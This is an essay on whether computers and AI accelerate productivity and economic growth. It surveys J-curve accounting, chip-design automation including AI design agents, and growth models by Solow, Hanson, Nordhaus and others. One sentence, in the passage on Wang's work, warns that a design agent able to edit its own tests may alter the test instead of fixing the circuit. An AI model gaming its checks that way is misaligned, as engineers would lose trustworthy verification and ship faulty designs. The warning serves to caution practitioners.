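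Reorganisation also distorts the statistics, making productivity growth look too slow while companies are investing and too fast once they benefit. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company takes 5 of its 100 workers off production for three years to redesign its work around new software. Its output falls by about 5% while its hours stay the same, so its measured productivity drops. The company has produced a better way of working, but the accounts don't record it as an investment. When the new methods later raise output, measured productivity jumps because the accounts don't count the redesign as an input.

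In their 2021 article, the three economists estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 would be about 16% above the official level if it included the hidden investments that went with computers and software. If they are right, TFP was higher and grew more steadily than the official figures show, and part of the swing between slump and boom was an accounting effect. The argument needs independent evidence of hidden investment. Otherwise it could fit any record, because slow growth could be taken as a sign of investment and fast growth as a sign of its rewards.

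The statistics may also miss some of what computers produce. When an online shop delivers a book in a day, or a car buyer chooses from more options, official output figures capture little of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied individual firms partly because customers pay for such improvements and the money shows up in a firm's sales. But unmeasured benefits can't easily explain changes in growth. To make the early 1980s look worse than the late 1990s, the statistics would have to have missed more in the earlier period, when there were far fewer computers.

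Some gains also disappear into extra work. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, points out that presentation software led well-paid professionals to make their own slides, badly, and that email, being easy to send, produced a flood of messages of little value. The photocopier let students copy articles much faster but didn't help them read any faster. He also describes a study by a team at Berkeley's business school, in which technology workers who used generative AI felt far more capable but took on tasks that used to belong to other people, worked through their breaks, and had trouble keeping up with several jobs at once. The study relied on observation and interviews, which are better evidence of how people spend the time they save than of how much they produce.

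Extra work of this kind could plausibly lower any one office's productivity, and Sassone's logs show how large the loss can be. But it does not easily explain the national figures, because email and presentation software spread through American offices in the late 1990s, when productivity growth was fastest.

### Productivity since 2019

American productivity growth has picked up again. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures from 5 November showing that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Quarterly figures vary a lot, however, and the increase over the previous twelve months was 2.1%. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

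Yearly productivity growth hasn't risen along with the use of AI. The Polish business daily Parkiet reports in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) that revised data put growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Of these years, 2024 had the fastest growth, even though companies used AI much more in 2026. If the J-curve applies to AI, heavy hidden investment could be holding the recent figures down, but that is still conjecture.

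In October 2025 Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reported a Goldman Sachs analysis that found the pickup concentrated in technology and related fields such as scientific research, engineering and consulting. Goldman thought it was too early to credit AI with all of the acceleration, although these industries have some of the best uses for it. The article also cites an MIT report in which 95% of 52 organisations had seen no return from their AI projects.

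Economists quoted in ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* in January 2026 said that investment in AI was raising output while hiring slowed. Spending on AI can raise measured output before AI makes anyone better at their job. When a technology company builds a data centre in the US, the construction and any American-made equipment count towards US output straight away. Productivity could therefore grow faster in the industries that supply AI even if their customers gained nothing from it.

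The industries on Goldman's list also employ many of the people who build tools. If AI were speeding up toolmaking, one would expect faster growth in engineering and research. But the same growth could come from strong demand for these industries' services or from the success of the fastest-growing "superstar" companies, among which Goldman found the pickup more evident. Industry totals can't separate these causes, but trials that give coding tools to only some programmers can.

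### Toolmakers in a national total

The boom of 1995–2004 and the slowdown after it are consistent with a gradual, one-time rise in the level of productivity as companies connected their computers and reorganised around them. In the late 1990s, information technology added 0.7 percentage points a year more to productivity growth than it had before. If it had done so throughout 1995–2004, productivity would have finished about 6.5% higher than otherwise.

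Information technology also added about two-thirds of a percentage point a year to growth in the two decades before the boom, and nearly as much in the eight years after it. A single round of adoption can't keep adding to growth for almost forty years. The contribution would have faded if toolmakers hadn't kept making computers better and cheaper.

Growth accounting takes these improvements as given. Suppose a quarter of the yearly progress in computing came from engineers using computers to design better ones. Without that help, the contribution of 0.64 points in 2004–12 would have been roughly 0.16 points lower. If the share were only a twentieth, the difference would have been about 0.03 points. The published figures would be the same in both cases, because they measure how much the tools improved, regardless of the cause.

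The direct gain in the toolmakers' own output would not be visible in the national data either. If 1% of the workforce makes tools, and computers gradually double the speed of their work over twenty years, national output per hour rises by about 1%, or 0.05 percentage points a year. Routine revisions to the data are larger than that. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised measured productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% a year to 2.2%.

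The column for producing IT is the part of the accounts closest to the toolmakers. IT-producing industries have never made up as much as 7% of American business output, so to add 0.49 points a year in the late 1990s, their TFP must have grown by more than 7% a year. That is several times the rate in the rest of the economy, and a strong feedback loop would produce such growth. But generous research spending could produce it without any feedback, and the computer industry spent a larger share of its revenue on research than any other manufacturing industry between 1978 and 1989. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know how long the same engineers would have taken to design the same chip with the computers of ten years earlier.

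## Computers used to design computers

Chip designers benefit unusually directly from their own products, because the processors they design go into the computers they use to design the next ones. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky responded to an argument he attributed to the commenter Tim Tyler, that progress in chips is already self-reinforcing because chip engineers use computers. He applied his windfall test to Intel to find out how much the computers matter.

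### The Intel test

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or electronic switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky used the name loosely for all exponential progress in computing and put the doubling time at eighteen months. Writing in 2008, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He also imagined giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they would get the speed without learning how anyone had achieved it. He guessed that the next doubling would take about nineteen months with the old machines and seventeen with the new ones.

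Ten years contain almost seven doublings of eighteen months, which multiply computing power by about 100. Cutting a doubling from eighteen months to seventeen speeds up progress by 6%. Comparing the two on a logarithmic scale gives an elasticity:

*elasticity = ln(18/17) / ln(100) ≈ 0.012*

If this guess is right, 1% more computing power makes progress 0.012% faster, and doubling it makes progress less than 1% faster. The 0.012% figure covers only the help from faster computers and leaves out everything else that changes as chips improve, so it isn't comparable with the threshold of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

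Under Amdahl's law, the two guesses are hard to reconcile. If faster computers save only the time that engineers spend waiting for them, a cut to seventeen months means that engineers wait for about one month in eighteen. With computers 100 times slower, that month would become more than eight years. For the old machines to add only one month, the engineers would have to wait for less than eight hours in the whole cycle. Both guesses can hold only if Intel could make up for slow machines in some other way. Yudkowsky thought it could, and wrote in the comments that Intel would link many 1998 computers together at a cost that would still be a tiny part of its income.

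### A former employee's answer

Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him. A commenter whom other readers called Jed said he had worked there, including two years running an AI lab in process engineering, which develops the methods for making chips. He thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power.

His first example was circuit simulation. A chip can run no faster than its slowest signal path allows, so engineers simulate the physics of the circuit to find that path and check a repair. A better simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin. The slowest path can change when they shrink the design, so they have to simulate it again. Computing power usually limited these simulations. His second example was a colleague who had written software to watch electric charges move around a working chip through an electron microscope. The colleague used it to find the source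 of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose.

Jed also denied that Intel could replace fast processors with a larger number of slow ones. Software that divides a simulation efficiently among many processors is hard to write and much harder to change, and few people can do it. If he was right, nineteen months was far too optimistic.

Asked for a number, he guessed that chip design time would shrink almost in proportion as computing power grew. He thought the same designers would work hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. As rough support, he pointed out that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. On this account, faster computers had kept progress going without speeding it up, and taking them away would do a lot of damage.

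He was much more cautious about manufacturing. He had never designed a manufacturing process, and the work requires many physical experiments, so he assumed "very conservatively" that faster computers wouldn't help it at all. The process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so on this assumption Moore's law in the strict sense would not speed up. Intel would use the extra computing power to try more radical designs.

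The effect on a whole cycle then depends on whether design and process development run one after the other or side by side. If each takes nine months and one follows the other, making design 100 times faster cuts the cycle from eighteen months to just over nine, an elasticity of 0.15. If they run side by side and process development takes longer, faster design saves no time.

Jed knew first-hand how engineers used simulations, so his account of that deserves more weight than Yudkowsky's guess. But he said he didn't really know what difference the computers would make overall.

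### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky contrasted Intel's engineers with his imaginary researchers, who are simulated human minds running on the chips they design. Each doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months of the researchers' own time. After the first, they think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of work take nine months on the calendar, and the eighteen after that take four and a half:

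*18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months*

An infinite number of doublings fits into three years. If the researchers moved to better chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the same doublings would take 26 months.

Several assumptions produce this infinity. Every doubling has to take the same amount of research, however many came before it, and chips can have no physical limit. Everything else a doubling requires must also speed up, so Yudkowsky gave his researchers fast robots and sensors, and had their customers and investors run on the same chips. He called the scenario unrealistic, and not very interesting because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. But it clearly passes his test for strong feedback. Chips from six doublings ahead would make these researchers 64 times as fast, while he expected a slightly larger improvement in chips to speed up Intel by 6%.

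A hard problem doesn't stop this loop. If the researchers were running 64 times as fast as people and met an obstacle that took ten years of thought, it would delay them by about eight weeks. A step that never speeds up matters far more. Suppose three of the first eighteen months are factory time that faster thinking can't shorten. The doublings then take 18 months, 10.5, 6.75 and so on, approaching three months each. The growth rate levels off at six times its initial value, so computing power no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

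### What design software automated

Chip designers have handed much of their work to software. They describe what a circuit should do in a specialised language, and programs turn the description into logic gates, which are simple circuits of about four transistors each. Other programs place the gates on the chip, connect them and check the result.

ITRS's *Design* (2011), a chapter of the chip industry's joint technology roadmap, estimates that one designer completed about 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2011, an average increase of 31% a year. Multiplying the roadmap's separate estimates within each type of change gives the following totals.

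| Change, 1990–2011 | Gain in gates per designer |
|---|---|
| Reusing blocks from earlier designs | 18-fold |
| Software for layout, checking and higher-level design | 5-fold |
| Filling a chip with many identical processor cores | 2-fold |
| Engineers who take a block from description to layout | 1.6-fold |
| All together | 300-fold |

New software accounts for a fivefold gain, or about 8% a year. Reusing finished blocks contributed much more. Reuse is a form of feedback, because past designs help to make new chips, but it doesn't depend mainly on faster computers. The two contributions overlap, because designers need software to fit old blocks into a new chip.

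The estimates are also rough. For 1999, a Japanese industry group put designers' output of new logic at six times the figure behind this table. ITRS calculated that a chip for portable devices, which cost about $26 million to design in 2011, would have cost $7.7 billion without the innovations made since 1993. ITRS's *Design* (2001) had made the same comparison with figures of $15 million and $342 million. Without the better methods, companies would have designed simpler chips instead of paying $7.7 billion, so the difference doesn't measure money they saved.

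Factories may have improved even faster than designers did. In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, warned that manufacturing productivity was growing by about 40% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, a design team would have to grow almost fivefold in ten years to use all the transistors available. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, says the industry never felt the effects of this gap, probably partly because designers can fill a larger chip with copies of blocks they already have.

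Better design tools left teams with more designs to check, and checking proved harder to speed up. By 2001, according to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, microprocessor teams had twice as many engineers verifying designs as producing them. Ten years later the roadmap described verification as a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions".

### What computers can do for factories

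Manufacturing a chip takes weeks, but developing a new manufacturing process takes years of experiments and a great deal of money. Factories cost billions of dollars. Both editions of the roadmap report that the industry invested far more in manufacturing processes than in design tools. The one-off manufacturing costs of a new chip, mainly for the masks that carry its circuit patterns, were just reaching $1 million in 2001 and had risen to several million by 2011. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that sending a single design for manufacture can now cost tens of millions.

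Jed was too cautious in assuming that computers do nothing to help with manufacturing. Manufacturers print circuits with light, a technique called lithography, and the printed shapes differ from those on the mask. ITRS describes how simulations help engineers choose a mask that prints close enough to the pattern they want, without paying for needless corrections. Jed's story of the electron microscope is another example of software that improved manufacturing.

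Computing power wasn't enough to keep density on its old path, though. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, which compares the roadmap's models with real chips, finds that density has failed to double with each new generation since 2008. It attributes this to the difficulty of printing finer patterns and to other manufacturing and performance problems. Engineers had far better computers by then than in 1998, and may have fallen further behind without them.

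### Eighteen times the research effort

The amount of research needed for each doubling of chip density is better evidence of whether the whole loop was getting stronger. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014, then divides it by the pay of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year. Research productivity, the proportional improvement per unit of research effort, therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

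The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is included. Bloom and colleagues find an eightfold fall when they weight each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. When they include only Intel and AMD, they find a 352-fold fall, but this mostly reflects the growth of two young companies, since Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. They also warn that they would overstate the fall if their data missed more research in the early years than in the later ones.

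Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog commentary on the paper, questions why anyone would expect constant effort. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first. Each researcher became far more productive if one counts transistors added instead of percentage growth. This is a fair reason not to find the result surprising, but percentage growth is the relevant measure for acceleration. If feedback from better computers had outweighed the growing difficulty of research, each doubling would have taken less effort than the one before.

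An 18-fold rise over about twenty-one doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. Better computers were helping the researchers throughout, so this is a net figure, and the work became harder by enough to outweigh that help. The table shows how much harder it must have become if computing power doubled along with density.

| Elasticity of research speed to computing power | Help from each doubling | Underlying rise in difficulty per doubling |
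|---|---|---|
| 0.012 (Yudkowsky's guess) | 0.8% | 15% |
| 0.15 (design half the cycle) | 11% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 62% |
| 1 (help fully proportional) | 100% | 129% |

Every row fits the same record of steady growth and rising effort, so the data can't settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Jed. They do show that the loop wasn't strong enough to maintain the pace without a growing research budget.

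Yudkowsky suggested an explanation for exponential growth that doesn't need strong feedback. Customers may care about percentage improvements in computing power, so Intel spends only what it takes to achieve a certain percentage. The rising research effort fits this explanation but doesn't rule out strong feedback.

If the number of researchers who run on their own chips stays the same, and each doubling takes the same 14% more of their time than the last, the doublings take 18 calendar months, then 10.3, then 5.9 and so on, for a total of 42 months instead of 36. Difficulty rising at the rate of the last half-century would therefore delay them only slightly, because each doubling of their speed far outweighs it. Three months of fixed factory time would slow them far more.

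### AI that lays out and designs chips

AI can now do some of the design work that people did in Jed's day. Google's AlphaChip, introduced in 2020, learns from practice how to arrange the parts of a chip. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean say in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used it for several of its most advanced chips and that outside chip makers have extended it. Alphabet trains AI on chips it designs itself, so AlphaChip is a case of AI helping to make the hardware for more AI.

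Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than other methods. A paper presented at a chip-design conference in 2023 questioned its results. Goldie and colleagues, who invented the system, reply that the critics never ran it as published. They say the critics didn't train it on earlier chips first, stopped training too soon, tested it on chips unlike modern ones, and used half as many graphics processors and a twentieth as many of the programs that gather experience. These objections are serious, but they don't establish that AlphaChip would have done better in a fair comparison. If the inventors are right about the processors, the quality of a layout depends partly on computing power, as Jed would have expected. But layout is only one stage of design, and AlphaChip's wide use doesn't show how much sooner a chip is finished.

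AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have since attempted the whole design. Krishna and colleagues at the company Verkor gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor and report that it produced a layout ready for manufacture in 12 hours. At one point the processor carried out instructions it should have skipped after a jump in the program. The agent traced the error by comparing the processor with Spike, a trusted simulator of the same type of processor. The final design ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz target. The company compares the processor's performance to that of a low-cost Intel processor from 2011.

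According to the same paper, leading-edge chips take hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and cost well over $400 million. Comparing those months with the agent's 12 hours would be misleading, because the agent's processor had a simple textbook structure and its layout used a research model of a manufacturing process rather than a real factory's. The agent could also check its work at every step against a correct answer from Spike. Designers of a new kind of chip may have no such reference, and verification often accounts for more than half of total spending. If an agent did everything else instantly but left verification as it was, the work would go only about twice as fast.

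The agents are improving quickly. Verkor's follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), describes how a newer version of the system took 80 hours to design a chip for running AI models. The earlier version was weak at planning a chip's overall structure and understanding signal timing, and it needed a very precise specification. Both reports come from the company that sells the technology, so independent tests would be more convincing.

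Other claims have less evidence behind them. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) predicts that autonomous design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people involved, but presents this as an opinion. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) reports promising tests in which agents wrote something close to ordinary software, used a compiler to turn it into a circuit description, and then refined the result. It cites OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, announced in August 2026, as an industrial example of this approach, but acknowledges that OpenAI has released no details of how it designed the chip.

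Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, argues for measuring how long it takes before a responsible engineer can accept a change. The software company Synopsys claims that AI can produce checked circuit descriptions up to 50 times faster. If that work takes a fifth of a project, a 50-fold speedup makes the whole project about 24% faster. Wang also warns that agents can produce more candidate designs than engineers and their software can check, so a team may accept fewer changes while generating more. A one-line change may force engineers to rearrange much of a chip, and an agent that can edit its own tests may change the test instead of fixing the circuit.

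Chip design has plenty of room for improvement. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, 75% of chip projects ran late and only 14% got a working chip from the first manufacturing run. A software vendor sponsored the survey, and the companies reported their own results. Wang finds no public record of how quickly teams get changes accepted from year to year, which one would need to tell whether AI is shortening chip projects.

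If agents do make design much cheaper, the result may be more kinds of chips rather than faster doublings. Krishna and colleagues point out that many possible chips would sell too few copies to justify the cost of designing them. Jed similarly thought in 2008 that if design became hundreds of times faster and the factories didn't change, Intel might produce hundreds of times as many designs. AI developers could still gain a lot of computing power from specialised chips, which can run their own tasks much faster than general ones, but they would have to design another chip for each new task.

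## Better tools as capital: higher output or faster growth

Better chips also help people who don't design chips. A company that spends $1 million a year on computers gets more computing for its money, produces more, and can then afford more machines, including some that make computers. This loop would exist even if better chips didn't help engineers design anything faster, and economists can work out its strength from standard growth models.

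### One better generation of tools

In the Solow model, an economy produces its output *Y* with capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y = K^α L^(1−α)*

Here α is capital's share of income, about a third. Let *q* be the quality of the equipment that a dollar buys. If people save a fraction *s* of output and spend it on equipment, they add *sqY* to the capital stock each year, while a fraction *δ* of the stock wears out:

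*yearly change in K = sqY − δK*

Capital stops growing when the two terms are equal, which means that *K/Y = sq/δ*. Output per worker is *(K/L)^α*, and substituting for *K* gives:

*Y/L = (sq/δ)^(α/(1−α))*

If α is a third, the exponent is a half, so doubling *q* multiplies output per worker by √2, a gain of 41%. Any growth from other sources then continues at its old rate, so the better equipment has produced a level effect.

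Part of the 41% is feedback. When quality doubles, the same spending eventually gives the country twice as much capital, which raises output by 26%, or a factor of 2^α. People save the same fraction of this higher output, so capital rises by another 26% and output by another 8%. The next two rounds add 2.6% and 0.9%. The exponents form a series:

*α + α² + α³ + … = α / (1 − α)*

On a logarithmic scale, each round is α times as large as the one before, so α acts as the gain ratio. When α is one-third, the feedback loop exists but dies out quickly.

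Yudkowsky's windfall test gives a similar answer. Suppose someone gives the country a large number of extra machines, and 6% of all machines wear out each year. Without feedback, the gift would shrink by 6% a year. But the extra machines produce extra output, some of which goes to replacing worn-out machines, so the gift still disappears, but at about 4% a year.

The gain from better quality arrives just as slowly. With the same 6% rate of wear, output is 15% higher ten years after quality doubles, 25% higher after twenty and 34% higher after forty. The extra growth starts at about 2% a year and falls to 0.6% by the twentieth year.

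### Tools that keep improving

Computers didn't double in quality once and then stop. To allow for steady improvement, suppose that computers earn 5% of national income and other capital earns 30%, and that the quality of computers per dollar rises by 20% a year. The direct effect on output is 5% of 20%, or one percentage point a year. The extra output pays for more computers and more of everything else, and since all capital together earns 35% of income, each round of this feedback is 0.35 times as large as the last. The long-run contribution to growth is:

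*0.05 × 0.20 / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year*

In this economy, growth accountants would credit only 1.1 points to computers and the rest to buildings and other machines, although nobody could have afforded those without the better computers.

This is a steady growth effect. After fifty years a dollar buys about 9,000 times as much computing as at the start, and computers still add 1.5 points to annual growth. The contribution stays constant because the model holds computers' share of income fixed. As computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend the same fraction of their income on it. If that share rose at the expense of labour, the contribution would grow quickly.

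| Computers' share of income | Labour's share | Multiplier from feedback | Contribution to growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 60% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 30% | 3.3 | 27 |

Doubling the share more than doubles the contribution, because a larger share also strengthens the feedback. So whether computers make growth accelerate depends less on how fast they improve than on whether they do a growing share of the work. The model also treats the 20% improvement rate as fixed. If research gets harder and the rate falls to 10%, every figure in the last column halves.

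### The worst project anyone funds

These calculations assume that people always save the same fraction of their income. In the 1998 essay that used cheap electricity as an example of a bottleneck, Hanson asked how much people would choose to save, and whether a new technology could change that enough to make growth explode.

He treated investment as a market. Technology determines which projects are possible and what they would earn, and human nature determines what return savers want. He assumed people value the future about 3% less for each year of waiting. When their consumption is growing, they also expect to be richer later, so they want roughly one more percentage point of return for each point of growth. With consumption per person growing at 2% a year, savers require a return of about 5%.

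If a new technology makes many projects return more than 5%, people save more and fund less profitable projects too, until the least profitable one funded returns only a little over 5%. Growth rises somewhat because people invest more, but the market return hardly moves. Hanson called this the slow growth mode, in which savers' impatience keeps returns low.

Hanson argued that competition uses up the enormous returns that the best projects might be expected to earn, because hardly anyone has a long-term right to a project that nobody has started. Suppose a new type of car would earn 30% a year if the first firm began work in ten years. A rival would start in seven years for an expected 20%, and another in four years for 12%. Firms keep moving the start earlier until one begins as soon as the expected return reaches an ordinary 5%. Hanson's own example was Microsoft, whose position in operating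 systems gave it very profitable opportunities that it had won in an open race. A tool that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may therefore leave the growth rate unchanged if investors see it coming.

The fast mode begins when savers have almost nothing left to add. With Hanson's figures for 1995, including population growth of 1.4%, his equations reduce to:

*required return = (3% − 1.4%) / (1 − fraction of returns reinvested)*

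In 1995 owners of capital reinvested about 68% of what they earned. At that share, the formula gives a required return of 5%. The required return rises to 16% if they reinvest 90%, and to 160% if they reinvest 99%. As the share approaches 100%, the world's wealth limits investment, so better technology raises returns and growth instead of increasing saving.

To push the economy that far, a tool would have to raise the return on even the worst project that anyone funds. It would have to make grain silos and blocks of flats more profitable, as well as chip factories and software companies. Hanson thought no single technology was likely to do this quickly. Computers, for instance, were getting cheaper much faster than anyone could train people who understood both computers and the business that used them. Growth could also explode only if investments, on balance, benefited people other than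 the investors and population growth didn't double.

Hanson did think that many technologies together might achieve this. He estimated that the fraction reinvested had risen from 34% in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, and a straight line through these figures reaches 100% around 2150. In a comment published with the essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the line rested on only three usable data points, and suggested that people might save more because saving had become safer. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was especially problematic and didn't expect better data to support it.

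Another weakness of the trend is that Hanson calculated the fraction reinvested from growth in population and consumption instead of measuring it. World population growth has since slowed to about 0.9% a year. If consumption per person still grows by 2% a year, his method gives a reinvested fraction of 58%, so by this measure the world has moved away from the fast mode.

### Machines that replace workers

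Hanson later wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that a revolutionary speed-up in growth needs an unprecedented tool, and that machines with human-level intelligence would be enough. Almost every project, including the worst one that anyone funds, needs workers, so machines that could replace them would come closer to meeting his condition than earlier tools did.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added such machines to a model much like Solow's. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while intelligent machines do the workers' jobs. Nobody builds intelligent machines as long as people are cheaper. Once the machines are cheaper, firms build as many as they can profitably use, and labour becomes another kind of capital. Growth then follows a more general version of the earlier formula:

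*growth = (growth in general technology + labour's share × population growth + computers' share × yearly fall in computer prices) / (1 − computers' share − other capital's share)*

Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1% a year, that population grows by 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years.

| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour's share | 25% | 0% |
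| Computers' share, including intelligent machines | 2% | 27% |
| Other capital's share, including education | 50% | 50% |
| Multiplier from feedback | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |

The shares add up to only 77% because Hanson made the cautious assumption that doubling every input would less than double output.

Growth becomes about ten times as fast, but stronger feedback only doubles it. The remaining factor of five comes mainly from assuming that machines doing human jobs get cheaper as fast as computers did. If their price fell by 3% a year instead of halving every two years, growth would be about 8%, which would still be extraordinary but far below 45%.

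Keeping some jobs for people makes less difference. If customers insisted on human service in work that earned 5% of output, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages rise with output while computers only assist workers. Once machines compete for the same jobs, wages fall about as fast as computer prices do, unless customers especially value being served by people. Human incomes could still rise quickly if people kept a constant share of the capital.

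In another version, technology improves as producers gain experience, instead of at a fixed rate. Hanson chose the strength of this learning so that output again doubled every 16 years. Shifting income from people to machines, so that people's share fell from 25% to 24.1%, then cut the doubling time to 13 months. Without learning, the same shift cut it only to 14 years. With learning, a further drop to 24% made growth accelerate without limit. A forecast that changes this much over a tenth of a percentage point isn't reliable, which may be why Hanson based his main estimates on the version without learning. He also cited a projection from historical trends whose median date for a switch to doubling every one to two years was around 2025, but no such switch has happened.

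*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews this kind of model. In the simplest case, machines can do everything that workers do, including building more machines, so capital's share of income approaches 1. Capital grows exponentially even if the machines never improve. If they do improve, growth accelerates, and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

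Land and natural resources can keep capital's share of income, α, below 1. If they earn 5% of income, full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95% and the multiplier, 1/(1 − α), from 1.5 to 20. General technical progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%. If some fixed resource were essential and machines could do little to replace it, growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

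They also describe a case in which machines build machines without people, while other goods still need human labour. If the stock of machines grew by 30% a year and capital's share of income in the consumer goods sector stayed at a third, consumption would grow by 10% a year, and workers in that sector would keep the other two-thirds. But if machines were poor substitutes for workers in making consumer goods, capital's share would not stay constant, and the shortage of workers would hold consumption back however many machines there were.

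Rapid growth in these models requires machines that can replace people, but the machines don't have to keep getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek point out that if such machines are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, though the models can't predict when.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who had traced the falling cost of computation, also looked for signs that the economy was heading this way. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), he defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

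His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms use more capital and less labour as capital gets cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, firms switch so much that capital's share of income rises, as in the first table. If it is 1, capital's share and the growth rate both stay constant. If it is below 1, spending shifts towards labour, and improvements in computers eventually stop mattering to the economy as a whole.

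In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the number of workers fixed, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth stayed moderate for about 70 years and then shot up, passing 20% a year around when capital's share passed 80%. Wages soared too, because the machines were imperfect substitutes for people and still made human work more valuable.

He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that technology was making cheaper. In American data for 89 categories from 1929 to 2012, the categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology took a growing share, but six information technology categories showed no consistent pattern. He then applied six tests to production.

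| What an approaching singularity should show | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Estimates are close to 1 |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive | Up almost half a point a year since 2000, reaching 80% around 2100 |
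| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | Positive | At least a century from 80% |
| Rapid growth that official statistics miss | Negative | No broad acceleration in industries that use IT |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog about Nordhaus's 2015 draft, called the tests a good standard for future work and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

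The tests are good evidence that growth wasn't about to explode in 2017, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. The elasticity matters most, and Nordhaus saw no reason why it should stay constant. AI that learned to do more human jobs would raise it, and the trends of 1960–2015 can't show when that will happen. Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because capital's share includes income from housing and other things unrelated to computers, and Nordhaus didn't claim to know why that share was rising.

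A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, accepted that the tests count against an early singularity, but thought they relied on data from a short period and strong assumptions about how technology develops. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* finds no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth this century.

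A more recent model also challenges the first test. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms collect data as they produce, and the data make their machines more productive at particular tasks. Returns to data can diminish steeply, but data don't wear out. The tasks complement each other, so at any moment capital and labour can be poor substitutes. Machines still keep taking over tasks, and when firms also accumulate capital, output becomes infinite in finite time. If the economy works like this, an elasticity of substitution below 1 today wouldn't rule out explosive growth later.

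### The tests rerun in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has regularly followed 12 indicators for signs of an AI-driven transformation since June 2026. It includes Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It leaves out the elasticity because economists can't estimate it reliably and often enough, and hidden productivity growth because nobody publishes regular figures for it.

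The lab's researchers dropped the ratio of capital to output as a test for a singularity because they think it would eventually fall, as each unit of capital produced more. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise because capital would grow faster than output. His negative result may therefore not count against a singularity.

The update of 1 July found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Rating | Indicators |
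|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, TFP and energy use; two measures of capital's share across supply chains |

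In the June edition, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab classified real interest rates as neutral. Higher rates could mean investors expect much faster growth, but governments and central banks also affect them.

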